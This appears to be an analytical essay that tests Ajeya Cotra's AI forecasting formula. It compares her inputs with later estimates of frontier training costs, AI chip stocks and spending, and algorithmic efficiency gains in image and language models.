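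GPT-4 was the most expensive run in the sample, at $40 million. Buying its hardware outright would have cost about $800 million. For four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of the whole project. They assumed that experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning brought the total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run, and they estimated staff time from the lists of contributors. Staff pay, including shares, made up 29–49% of the project's cost. This estimate is the least certain, because the researchers had to guess how much of their time each contributor spent on the model.

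Epoch AI now estimates that training costs grow 3.5× a year. This fits other current estimates: multiplied by the 1.49× annual growth in price-performance, it gives 5.2×, close to the measured 5× growth in training compute. The agreement is only a limited check, because estimates of cost and compute usually start from the same figures for chips and hours.

### Whether a $1 billion run arrived by 2025

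Cotra's forecast of a $1 billion training run by 2025 looked too high for several years. She lowered its probability in 2022, and the tournament's superforecasters expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million, less than GPT-4 had cost. Cottier and colleagues extrapolated from GPT-4's cost at 2.4× growth a year and expected the first $1 billion run by the start of 2027. They also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said that a developer would probably spend close to $1 billion on one run in 2024.

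No developer has published a figure that settles the question, but the cost of Grok 4, the largest run with a compute estimate, can be estimated roughly. By Epoch AI's figures, an H100 cost $26,000 in 2025. Cottier's allowances for the server and network raise that to about $52,000, and a year's use accounts for about $17,000 of it. At 40% of its peak 16-bit speed, the chip performs 1.25 × 10²² FLOP in that year, or about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would then have cost about $700 million, plus energy. If costs had grown 3.5× a year from GPT-4's, a run in July 2025 would have cost a similar amount. At 2.4× a year, it would have cost about $300 million.

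Measured by amortised cost, the largest known run of 2025 probably cost somewhat less than $1 billion. At cloud prices, which are about twice as high, it would have cost more than $1 billion. The cloud comparison is arguably fairer to Cotra, because she took her 2020 price from a cloud rental. She also expected the most expensive run to be one that its developer had not released, and such a run would be missing from the data. Her forecast was right to within about a factor of two, much closer than later forecasts made with more data.

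Her original price-performance value for 2025, 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, is a little over half the H100 figure from the same calculation. So she set price-performance somewhat too low and spending somewhat too high, and the two errors cancelled in her projection of training compute. Both errors were small, which supports Astral Codex Ten's judgement that she was "pretty close" on each.

Her 2022 correction moved the price further from the truth, at least for developers who bought from Nvidia. Her revised 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar is about five times the H100 figure. About two-fifths of the discrepancy (on a logarithmic scale) was there from the start, because by the same method an A100 delivers about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, not the 9.4 × 10¹⁷ she had assumed for 2020. The rest arose because frontier runs lag behind the newest hardware. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5,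 the largest models of early 2025, were trained on clusters of about 100,000 H100s, though Blackwell chips were already on sale. Google is the likely exception, since it gets TPUs at cost and may have come close to her revised figure.

### A developer's whole compute bill

The final training run accounts for only a small part of what a leading developer spends on computation. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and its president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026. A $1 billion run is about 6% of OpenAI's 2025 cloud compute spending.

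Much of the rest pays for inference, which means running finished models for users. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between inference and R&D in 2025, whereas R&D had the larger share in 2024. Most of the R&D compute in 2024 went into experiments rather than final training runs. The estimate that a whole project takes up to four times the compute of its final run was reasonable for GPT-4 but is therefore probably too low for current projects. Cotra's allowance of two to ten times, which covered all project costs, has held up better.

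Total spending on compute is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Publications* page reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing about 4× a year and OpenAI's about 3×.

Cotra's formula uses what a developer is willing to spend on a run, but these totals show only what it could spend. She expected the largest run to cost $100 billion in 2040. A company with a yearly compute bill of $40 billion or $50 billion could already spend a tenth of that, several billion dollars, on one run. Whether it does so depends on what else it could earn or discover with the chips.

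### Counting the chips

Developers disclose little about individual training runs, so Epoch has begun to count hardware instead. It has separate datasets on AI chip sales, who owns the chips, who uses them, and the largest data centres. It converts different chips to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing capacity, so that it can add them up.

According to the sales data, about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. Not all of these were running, because chips take time to install. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were in operation if the delay between sale and use was three months, and about 12 million if it was six. Google owned roughly a quarter of the chips sold and Meta a tenth.

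Owners are often not the users. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, while Google rents many of its own to other companies. Epoch AI's dataset on users gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
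| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The evidence is best for OpenAI, the only one of the five to publish its electrical capacity over time. That capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI converts power into chips using the specifications of Nvidia's servers and an assumed mix of chip generations. As a check, it divided OpenAI's reported cloud bill by plausible prices per GPU-hour and got a broadly similar answer. The count for OpenAI leaves out chips that Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to Microsoft's own customers, which might add a quarter. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because the researchers know the parent company's total much better than the AI laboratory's share of it.

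The newest figures come from chip sales and data centres. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6× in 2023 and has grown 2.5× a year since 2024. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, nearly as much as OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. In October 2026 Epoch AI added a dataset on chip imports, which uses customs records to estimate each country's share.

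H100-equivalents measure peak speed, so they have the same weakness as the price series. Serving AI agents depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips. Using an index that accounts for both, Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to serve agents grew 4.6× in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6×.

### How long spending can outgrow the supply of chips

A developer's computing power can grow faster than the world's supply of AI chips only if the developer takes a larger share of that supply. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4× a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3× in 2025. The five developers in the table together used about 6 million H100-equivalents, less than half of those in operation, so they could increase their share for a while.

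In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the world's compute and expand their compute 4× a year while the world total grows 3×. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. If the total instead grows only 2.5× a year, the current rate for new chips, the two companies would need every chip in the world after about three and a half years.

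A single training run has more room to grow than a developer's whole fleet of chips. At 40% utilisation, the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 could perform about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a year, and training Grok 4 used 0.25% of that. If the largest run keeps growing 5× a year and world capacity grows 2.5× to 3×, the largest run will use 5% of a year's world capacity around 2030 or 2031. A run of that size lasting six months would occupy a tenth of the world's chips, about the share that OpenAI now uses for everything. Until then, developers can keep enlarging their final runs by moving chips away from experiments and inference, though this will increasingly hold back both.

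After that, the growth of frontier compute depends on how fast the industry can add chips, which depends partly on manufacturing. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the supply of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited output in 2025, not the supply of the processors themselves. A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. Money is the firmer limit. Epoch AI expects capital spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and such spending already takes up most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies leading the construction.

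Those companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. Combined with a 49% yearly gain in price-performance, that makes new computing capacity grow about 2.5× a year, which matches the measured rate. To sustain 4× a year from supply alone, spending would have to grow about 2.7× a year, from $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. If capital spending instead grew only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year, new capacity would grow about 1.5× a year, nearly all of it from better chips. That is slower than the 1.9× a year that Cotra's inputs imply for training compute after 2025.

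## Measuring algorithmic efficiency in image recognition

The third trend in Cotra's formula, the algorithmic gain, is harder to measure than spending or price-performance because nobody buys or sells it. Researchers usually report progress as higher accuracy, which reflects both better methods and more computation. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) separates the two by holding accuracy fixed and measuring how much computation later designs needed to reach it.

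### Retraining to AlexNet's accuracy

The fixed target was AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test in which a program sorts photographs into categories. The version of AlexNet that Hernandez and Brown trained had the right category among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test images. They compared it with 15 later designs, mostly using open-source code with its suggested settings, and noted how many passes through the 1.28 million training images each design took to match AlexNet. The compute is then

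training FLOP = passes × images per pass × operations per image × 3

where the 3 covers the forward pass and a backward pass that costs twice as much. AlexNet took 90 passes at 0.77 billion operations per image, which comes to 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. EfficientNet-b0, the best design of 2019, took 4 passes at 0.39 billion, or 6.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, about 44 times less. (The AlexNet figure is about half the one in OpenAI's 2018 analysis, probably because the counting software treats a multiplication and the addition that follows as one operation. This does not affect the ratio.)

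Six designs held the record at some point. The dates come from OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, a public table of the results.

| Design | Date | Passes needed | Operations per image (billions) | Saving over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3× |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11× |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 21× |
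| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44× |

A 44-fold saving is about 5.5 halvings (log₂ 44 ≈ 5.5), or one every 15.4 months over the 84 months from AlexNet to EfficientNet. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of all six savings gives a halving time of 16 months, the figure Hernandez and Brown report. Moore's law, taken as a doubling every two years, would have cut the cost of the same training run 11-fold over the same period.

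The result is moderately sensitive to training details. AlexNet was within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 passes. If its developers had stopped there, the reduction in compute would have been 30-fold and the halving time about 17 months. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule for lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) in the later designs, which often doubled or quadrupled the measured efficiency without much effect on final accuracy. A twofold error in the 44-fold estimate would move the halving time by about three months.

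They repeated the comparison at the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger design from 2015, to see whether the rate depended on the target, and found a halving time of 17 months. They called this check shallow, and its numbers don't agree well. They list a tenfold saving over four years, which implies a halving time of 14 months rather than 17, and the compute figures in OpenAI's public table differ by a factor of 23 instead of 10.

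### Faster gains in translation and games

Outside image recognition, Hernandez and Brown compared pairs of systems and found much faster rates.

| Task | Older system | Newer system | Saving | Period | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–French translation | Seq2Seq | Transformer | 61× | 3 years | 6 months |
| English–French translation | GNMT | Transformer | 9× | 1 year | 4 months |
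| Go | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | 8× | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2, a video game | OpenAI Five | OpenAI Five Rerun | 5× | 2 months | 25 days |

For the first row, they estimated that Seq2Seq took 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for its full run, but it matched Seq2Seq about a fifth of the way through, so it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 4.0 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (0.2 × 3.3 × 10¹⁸), or about 61.

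None of these rates is a good basis for a long extrapolation. Each comes from two systems, and both translation comparisons end with the transformer, an unusually important advance. The Go and Dota results each come from one research group improving its own system. Part of the Dota saving is not algorithmic, because the game's publisher kept changing the rules during the original ten-month run, while the rerun needed to learn only the final version.

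Hernandez and Brown still thought the image result probably underestimated progress in the most compute-intensive areas of AI. Efficiency had improved faster in other areas, and their method starts counting only once some system has reached the target, so it leaves out AlexNet's contribution in making that accuracy feasible. They suggested that scaling up DQN, an early program for playing video games, to AlphaGo's level of play could easily have taken 1,000 times more compute than AlphaGo used. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, a summary of the study, likewise describes new capabilities as a larger share of conceptual progress than measured efficiency gains.

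They also multiplied their efficiency gain by the growth in training compute that OpenAI had found earlier, combining efficiency and compute as Cotra's formula does. Physical compute for the largest runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and algorithms had become 25 times as efficient, so effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. They called this calculation speculative.

### How 16 months became two to three and a half years

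Cotra lengthened the 16 months to two years for the three anchors with the largest compute requirements and to between three and three and a half years for the others. These figures cover steady, incremental improvement. In the section of her report that Astral Codex Ten reprints, she distinguishes this from breakthroughs that make an impossibly large training run feasible. She gives three reasons for the longer times.

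One argument for a longer halving time is that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark such as ImageNet. The argument works if researchers had been optimising what Hernandez and Brown measured, and if the compute savings would not carry over to broader tasks. The first condition holds only loosely. Researchers competed on ImageNet, but they mostly tuned their designs for final accuracy, and none of the later designs was built to reach AlexNet's accuracy with little compute. The second is also doubtful, because Hernandez and Brown attribute the savings to fairly general techniques, such as residual connections, which let signals skip layers of a network. But they allowed that these techniques might help much less with some other tasks, including certain kinds of reasoning.

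Cotra also argued that researchers would have to improve efficiency on a transformative task indirectly, by working on proxies such as image classifiers and language models. This would slow progress only if some of each gain were lost between the proxy and the real task, and less should be lost when the two are more alike. The argument is weaker now than it was in 2020, because the leading developers have since concentrated on general-purpose models, which resemble a transformative model far more than an image classifier does.

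Finally, a transformative model might need progress on several partly independent problems, such as vision, language and motor control. This would slow overall progress only if some parts lag, or if a limited number of researchers must divide their time. If separate groups reduce the compute needed for each part at the same rate, the total falls at that rate too. But suppose two parts start out needing equal compute, and the requirement halves every 16 months for one and every 48 months for the other. After four years, the first needs an eighth of its original compute and the second needs half. The total has fallen 3.2-fold instead of 8-fold, which is equivalent to halving every 29 months, well within Cotra's range.

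Each reason could be right, but Cotra had no measurement of how large any of the three effects was, and Hernandez and Brown themselves thought 16 months was already too slow.

### A regression across published models

Two years later, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch estimated the rate without training any networks in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022). They used the developers' published results for 124 vision models tested on ImageNet, taking at most three models from each paper. They excluded later re-implementations of old designs and designs found by automated search, such as EfficientNet.

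They fitted this model of accuracy:

P = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute)

D = β₁ + β_year × (year − 2012) + β_data × ln(data)

P is the share of test images a model classifies correctly with its first guess. C and D are the logarithms of its effective compute and effective data, and σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Because P is a product, a model with too little compute or data performs badly even if it has plenty of the other. The two terms for the year represent algorithmic progress, which makes a newer model more accurate with the same compute or data. The full version adds random noise.

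The halving time follows from the equation for C. A year of progress raises C by α_year, and multiplying compute by m raises it by α_compute × ln m. A year of progress is therefore worth as much as a doubling of compute (m = 2) when α_year equals α_compute × ln 2, and in general

halving time in years = ln 2 × α_compute ÷ α_year

The estimates of 0.154 for α_compute and 0.159 for α_year imply that the required compute halves every 0.67 years, or about eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the model to resampled versions of the data and report an average halving time of 8.95 months, with a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.4 months. At that average, the required compute falls by a factor of 2.5 each year, with a range from 1.4 to 10.

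This interval includes Hernandez and Brown's 16 months and the two years that Cotra used for her larger anchors, but not three years. The study suggests that she assumed progress was too slow, but does not prove it. Later estimates are harder to reconcile with any of her values. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, which draws on many benchmarks, finds that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, which means it halves every 4.6 months.

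If the halving time is nine months, Cotra's three-year value was too long mainly because the measurement she started from was too long. Her own adjustment accounts for about two-fifths of the error in halvings per year, and the difference between the two studies accounts for the rest.

Erdil and Besiroglu also divided past gains in accuracy between compute, data and algorithms. In a model like theirs, the credit each input gets depends on the order in which the inputs are changed, so they used Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over every possible order. Between AlexNet and ViT-e, a very large model, algorithms contributed 42% of the improvement, compute 44% and data 15%. Between AlexNet and ResNeXt-101, a much earlier model than ViT-e, algorithms contributed 71%. *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022), a summary of the study, gives the overall split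 as roughly 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data. More than three-quarters of the algorithmic share came from better use of compute, the kind of progress that Cotra's formula represents, and the rest from better use of data.

### Easy and hard targets

Erdil and Besiroglu attribute their faster rate mainly to AlexNet's accuracy being an easy target. On a plot of accuracy against training compute, the compute saved by a new design is the horizontal distance between its curve and the old design's. At low accuracy the distance may be small, because a little extra compute lets the old design reach the target. As the target rises, the old design's curve flattens and the distance grows. At an accuracy the old design could never reach, the saving is infinite. Hernandez and Brown measured the distance at low accuracy, while Erdil and Besiroglu's regression draws on models at every level.

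Astral Codex Ten uses this explanation in its account of what went wrong with the forecast, saying that AlexNet was an easy task and that progress has been faster at the frontier, where tasks are hard. The appendix to Erdil and Besiroglu's paper gives estimates for five targets.

| Target (correct first guesses) | Halving time |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
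| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.7 months |

The halving time varies about tenfold, but nearly all of the variation comes from the last row, a level that only the newest models could reach. At 60%, a target even easier than AlexNet's score of about 63%, the halving time is under eight months, less than half of Hernandez and Brown's figure. An easy target therefore cannot fully explain why one study found 16 months and the other nine.

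Some of the remaining difference probably comes from retraining. Hernandez and Brown believed that their copy of AlexNet had better initial parameter values than the original, which would make the old design look more efficient and the later savings smaller. Most of the record-setting designs in their comparison also used fewer operations per image than AlexNet, whereas some methods are worthwhile only in large models. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who gave a small Vision Transformer the same compute as a 1989 network and found that it performed poorly. A regression that includes the largest published models captures the benefits of these large-model methods.

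Erdil and Besiroglu also suggest that re-implementations gain from faster modern software libraries. This is less convincing, because both studies measure compute in FLOP, and a faster library shortens a training run without reducing the number of operations. Faster libraries could affect the regression where compute is estimated from training time and an assumed utilisation, but most of the estimates are based on a model's design and the number of passes.

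### What a regression gives up

Retraining let Hernandez and Brown run a controlled experiment with one dataset, one target and nearly the same training procedure, so most of the difference in compute came from the models' designs. A regression, by contrast, attributes to algorithms any improvement over the years that is not captured in the compute or data figures, including more careful tuning. Newer models also tend to be larger, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the date from that of compute.

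The fitting problems that Erdil and Besiroglu describe are consistent with this. Quite different parameter values fit their data almost equally well, and in 2% to 5% of the resampled datasets the estimates switched to one of these alternatives. They had to add prior assumptions about the parameters to keep the estimates realistic. They also had too few early models to estimate a changing rate of progress, so they assumed a constant one. The study therefore cannot show whether progress sped up or slowed down.

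A regression can cover targets that are infeasible to test by experiment. For example, retraining AlexNet until it matched a model from 2021 might take an impossible amount of compute, or never succeed. But the estimate for such a case describes a training run that nobody has done, and Erdil and Besiroglu warn that the regression may be unreliable far from the data.

Neither method shows what would happen to algorithmic progress if compute stopped growing. In the LessWrong discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, one reader inferred from the split between compute and algorithms that a ban on training runs larger than today's would at most roughly double the time to advanced AI, because algorithms would keep improving. Another objected that researchers find better algorithms by running many experiments, so compute causes part of the progress attributed to algorithms. The first replied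 that these experiments are mostly small and would continue under such a ban. A third thought that large runs probably mattered to some extent, since some techniques work well only at scale. The objection about experiments also applies to Cotra's formula, in which the algorithmic gain depends only on the date. If a shortage of chips or money slowed the growth of compute for experiments, her formula would project the same algorithmic trend, though actual progress would probably slow.

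## Measuring algorithmic efficiency in language models

Language models provide a better test of Cotra's third trend than image classifiers do because they more closely resemble a transformative model, but their algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3× to 60× for the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability. Over five years, the low figure compounds to about 240-fold and the high one to nearly 800 million-fold. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers use "algorithmic progress" to mean several different quantities.

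### A scaling law that includes the date

Most later work starts from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They used the same kind of regression for text that Erdil and Besiroglu had used for vision. They gathered results for more than 400 models from around 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. Every result was a score on one of three standard texts, two drawn from Wikipedia and the third from the Penn Treebank. They also had the date, parameter count and amount of training text for 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. The main fit uses at most three models from any one paper, which excludes about 50 of the 231.

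The score is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss, and the researchers started from this scaling law:

L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model could avoid, and the other two terms are the errors caused by a finite model and finite data. Ho and his colleagues then let both inputs become more effective each year:

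effective N = N × e^(n × years since the base year)

effective D = D × e^(d × years since the base year)

Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the two rates add, and

halving time in years = ln 2 ÷ (n + d)

They tried about 90 versions of this model and judged each by how well it predicted results left out of the fit. Their preferred version omits E, which could not be estimated reliably from the data, and uses one rate of progress for all three texts. In this version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a fall of about 2.7× a year, with a range of 1.8× to 6.4×. Pooling the ten best versions gives a halving time of 7.8 months and a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

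Even the slow end of the main interval is faster than the two years that Cotra assumed for her largest anchors. But the interval is less reliable than it looks. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho reassessed the study and gave a range of 1.5× to 64× per year after the data were updated, though the central estimate did not change.

The model also assumes a constant rate of progress. When the researchers let the rate change once, they found a pronounced acceleration if the change was set at the start of 2017, but only slight accelerations at other dates. This is weak evidence that progress sped up.

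### Dividing the credit with compute

Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies that better algorithms had the same effect as about 22,000 times more compute. (A gain that large takes about ten years if the compute required halves every 8.4 months.) Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. Measured in orders of magnitude, about 58% of that growth came from physical compute.

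Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values to estimate how much scale and algorithms each contributed to the improvement in predicted perplexity between pairs of models. Larger models and datasets account for 60–95% of the improvement and algorithms for 5–40%. The algorithmic share is 19% between a recurrent network from 2012 and GPT-3, but only 7% between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-3, because compute grew so much in those years. Algorithms had a larger share in the vision study, about 45%.

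The transformer alone improved performance as much as 7.2 times more compute would have (interval 3.3 to 46). On a logarithmic scale, that is about a fifth of all algorithmic progress since 2014, or nearly two years of progress.

Nobody has observed a 22,000-fold saving in compute. Ho and his colleagues point out that no comparison in their data shows even a 10,000-fold saving, because early researchers never trained language models with enough compute for such a comparison. They also warn that some innovations help only in large models, so the trend does not imply that a tiny modern model could match a huge old one.

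### Developers choose their compute

Parker Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected to another of the regression's assumptions, that all developers have the same algorithms in a given year. In practice, some have better algorithms than others, and a developer decides how much compute and data to use after seeing how well its algorithms work.

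The problem is easiest to see with data alone. If E and the model-size term are negligible, the equation becomes

ln L = ln b − β ln D − β × d × years − β × ε

where ε is the part of a developer's data efficiency that differs from the average for its year. The regression leaves ε out. Suppose developers with good methods train on less data because they can lead the field without more. Models with little data then perform surprisingly well, so the fitted value of β is too low. The estimated rate of progress is the coefficient on years divided by β, so it comes out too high. If developers with good methods instead use more data, the estimate comes out too low.

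Whitfill simulated this with the actual dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study. He set true progress at 45% a year and varied the correlation between ε and the logarithm of dataset size. The estimate was 16.5% with a correlation of 0.5 and 93% with a correlation of −0.5. At the extremes, the estimates were off by about a factor of four in either direction. He cautions against taking the magnitudes too seriously, because they depend on his assumption about how much developers differ.

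Developers seem to differ widely in algorithmic efficiency. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the compute needed to reach a given capability varies by up to 61× between developers. If the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, a 61× difference equals about four years of progress.

Whitfill also made a first guess at the size of the real bias. Experiments that hold algorithms fixed put β at about 0.37, while the regression put it at about 0.04, which suggests that the growth rate could be nine times too high. The halving time would then be more than six years instead of 8.4 months.

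This comparison probably exaggerates the problem. The experimental exponent describes only the loss above the unavoidable floor E, whereas the preferred regression has no floor. A given improvement is a smaller fraction of the total loss than of the loss above E, so omitting the floor lowers both β and the coefficient on years, and their ratio can stay much the same. Ho and his colleagues found that including E did not change their halving times. Selection therefore makes the estimate uncertain, but the factor of nine is only weak evidence that the estimate is too high.

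### Savings that grow with the size of the run

Experiments avoid this selection problem. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) replaced the components of a small modern transformer one at a time with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most single changes saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes since the LSTM, the recurrent design that preceded the transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlap.

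For changes the experiments did not cover, published estimates suggest further gains of about 2× from mixture-of-experts designs, up to 3× from better data and 1.6× from better ways of splitting text into tokens. The total is about 76×, far short of 22,000×.

To look for the rest, the researchers trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. Suppose the avoidable part of the loss falls in proportion to C^(−p) for the old design and C^(−q) for the new one, where C is training compute and q is larger than p. The new design matches the old with compute proportional to C^(p/q), so

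saving ∝ C^(1 − p/q)

Extended to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model of 2023, the experiments give this account:

| Change | Saving | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to the transformer, as first scaled | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

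Algorithmic efficiency grew 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023, and 88% of that growth comes from two changes whose value depends on scale. In a regression on dates, the growing value of those two changes would look like steady invention.

The measured rate of efficiency improvement then depends heavily on which algorithm is the starting point. For a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that differ only in size, with compute growing 4.1× a year, the efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows about 63% a year, while the advantage over ordinary transformers stays at 2×.

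The extrapolation is the weak point, because the result for 2023 lies five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM runs, which used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP according to Epoch AI. An earlier version of the study arrived at 6,930×, about twice the present total. The conclusion about shares is more robust, because the two changes still account for more than half of the total when the researchers vary the measured difference in exponents by 25%. Scale also cannot explain all of the progress, since models became more capable in 2025 without much growth in training compute.

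Steven Byrnes draws the stronger conclusion in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of the method. He thinks the core learning algorithm has become at most about ten times as efficient since 2018, or roughly 30% a year, not counting the transformer itself and the better balance of model size and data. He allows 2–3× for mixture of experts, less than 1.5× for five smaller changes together, and another 2× for tricks that the experiments omitted.

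Those are rough allowances from someone who describes himself as far from an expert, and he raised the total from 3–5× after readers objected. Still, 30% a year is within Cotra's range of 22% to 41%, so her estimate was about right on this narrow definition of an algorithm.

### Better data

The narrow definition leaves out the quality of the training text. Ho and colleagues could not separate better data from better use of data, so their halving time includes both. Patel and Han tested the two separately in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026. They took publicly documented training recipes from 2019 to 2025, starting with GPT-2's, and public datasets from the same years. They trained small models on combinations of these recipes and datasets, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

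Switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both together improved efficiency 1.57× a year, halving the compute needed about every 18 months.

The combined gain of 1.57× a year compounds to about 15× over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains from recipes and data gives 44×. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But effects that add in benchmark scores don't necessarily multiply when measured in compute, and here the compute gains overlap, as those from the component changes did in the earlier experiments.

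Their rate could be too low for the largest models, because they did not test synthetic data or text written by paid experts, and because some recipe changes matter mainly for keeping very large runs stable. It could also be too high, because careful filtering may help small models most. A large model can learn from mediocre text too, and a developer that filters hard may have to repeat the same text many times.

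### Catching up with models that already exist

Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a capability level that some model has already reached. The simplest way to measure it is to pick a benchmark score, find the models that reached it with successively less compute, and fit a line. Aaron Scher did this in December 2025 for models released since 2023, using training compute from Epoch AI's database and scores from an index of ten benchmarks. Epoch AI lists his median across score levels as 16× a year, which means the compute needed halves every three months. An average that gives more weight to the levels he trusted most is nearly 60× a year, or a halving every two months.

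Estimates of the yearly compute saving at a single score level ranged from about 2× to 30,000×, because most trend lines are based on only a handful of models. With so few models, the method easily goes wrong. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the compute. If the compute needed fell fivefold every month for a year, the total saving would be 5¹², or about 240 million-fold.

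Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected that the result depended on two inefficient models. He thought the developers of Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 had used a lot of compute to make up for weaker methods, so later models could match them with much less. When Scher removed both models, the weighted average fell from about 57× to 44×, and the median stayed at 16×. Shah accepted that he was wrong, though he still preferred the median because outliers affect it less. He also thought that 3× a year was too low for catch-up. Their forecasts for the following year were not far apart, at about 20× for Scher and 13× for Shah.

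Shah's other concerns are harder to dismiss. Developers of newer models may have tuned them for the benchmarks, or the test questions may have leaked into the training data. Newer models also reason at length before answering, so some of the compute they appear to save in training is instead used each time somebody runs the model.

Epoch AI's broader study of benchmarks, whose main estimate is 6× a year, includes a direct check much like Scher's. Epoch AI looked for models that matched an earlier level of performance with less compute and found efficiency gains of 2× to 400× a year, with a central value of about 10×.

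Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can let developers catch up very quickly. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT with about 3% of its training compute. Such comparisons normally leave out the compute used to train the larger model. Epoch AI's main estimate excludes models known to be distilled, whereas Scher included them because developers who are catching up do use existing models. His choice is right for estimating how soon other developers can afford to reproduce a dangerous capability, but not for estimating when the first developer will reach a new level, since that developer has no better model to learn from.

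### The cost of training and the cost of running

In a 2025 passage quoted by Byrnes, Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed that efficiency was improving about 4× a year. He started from a rate of 1.68× a year, which he credited to a 2020 paper by his team. That rate is equivalent to Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time. He thought progress had since sped up, and that the old figure left out efficiency and hardware.

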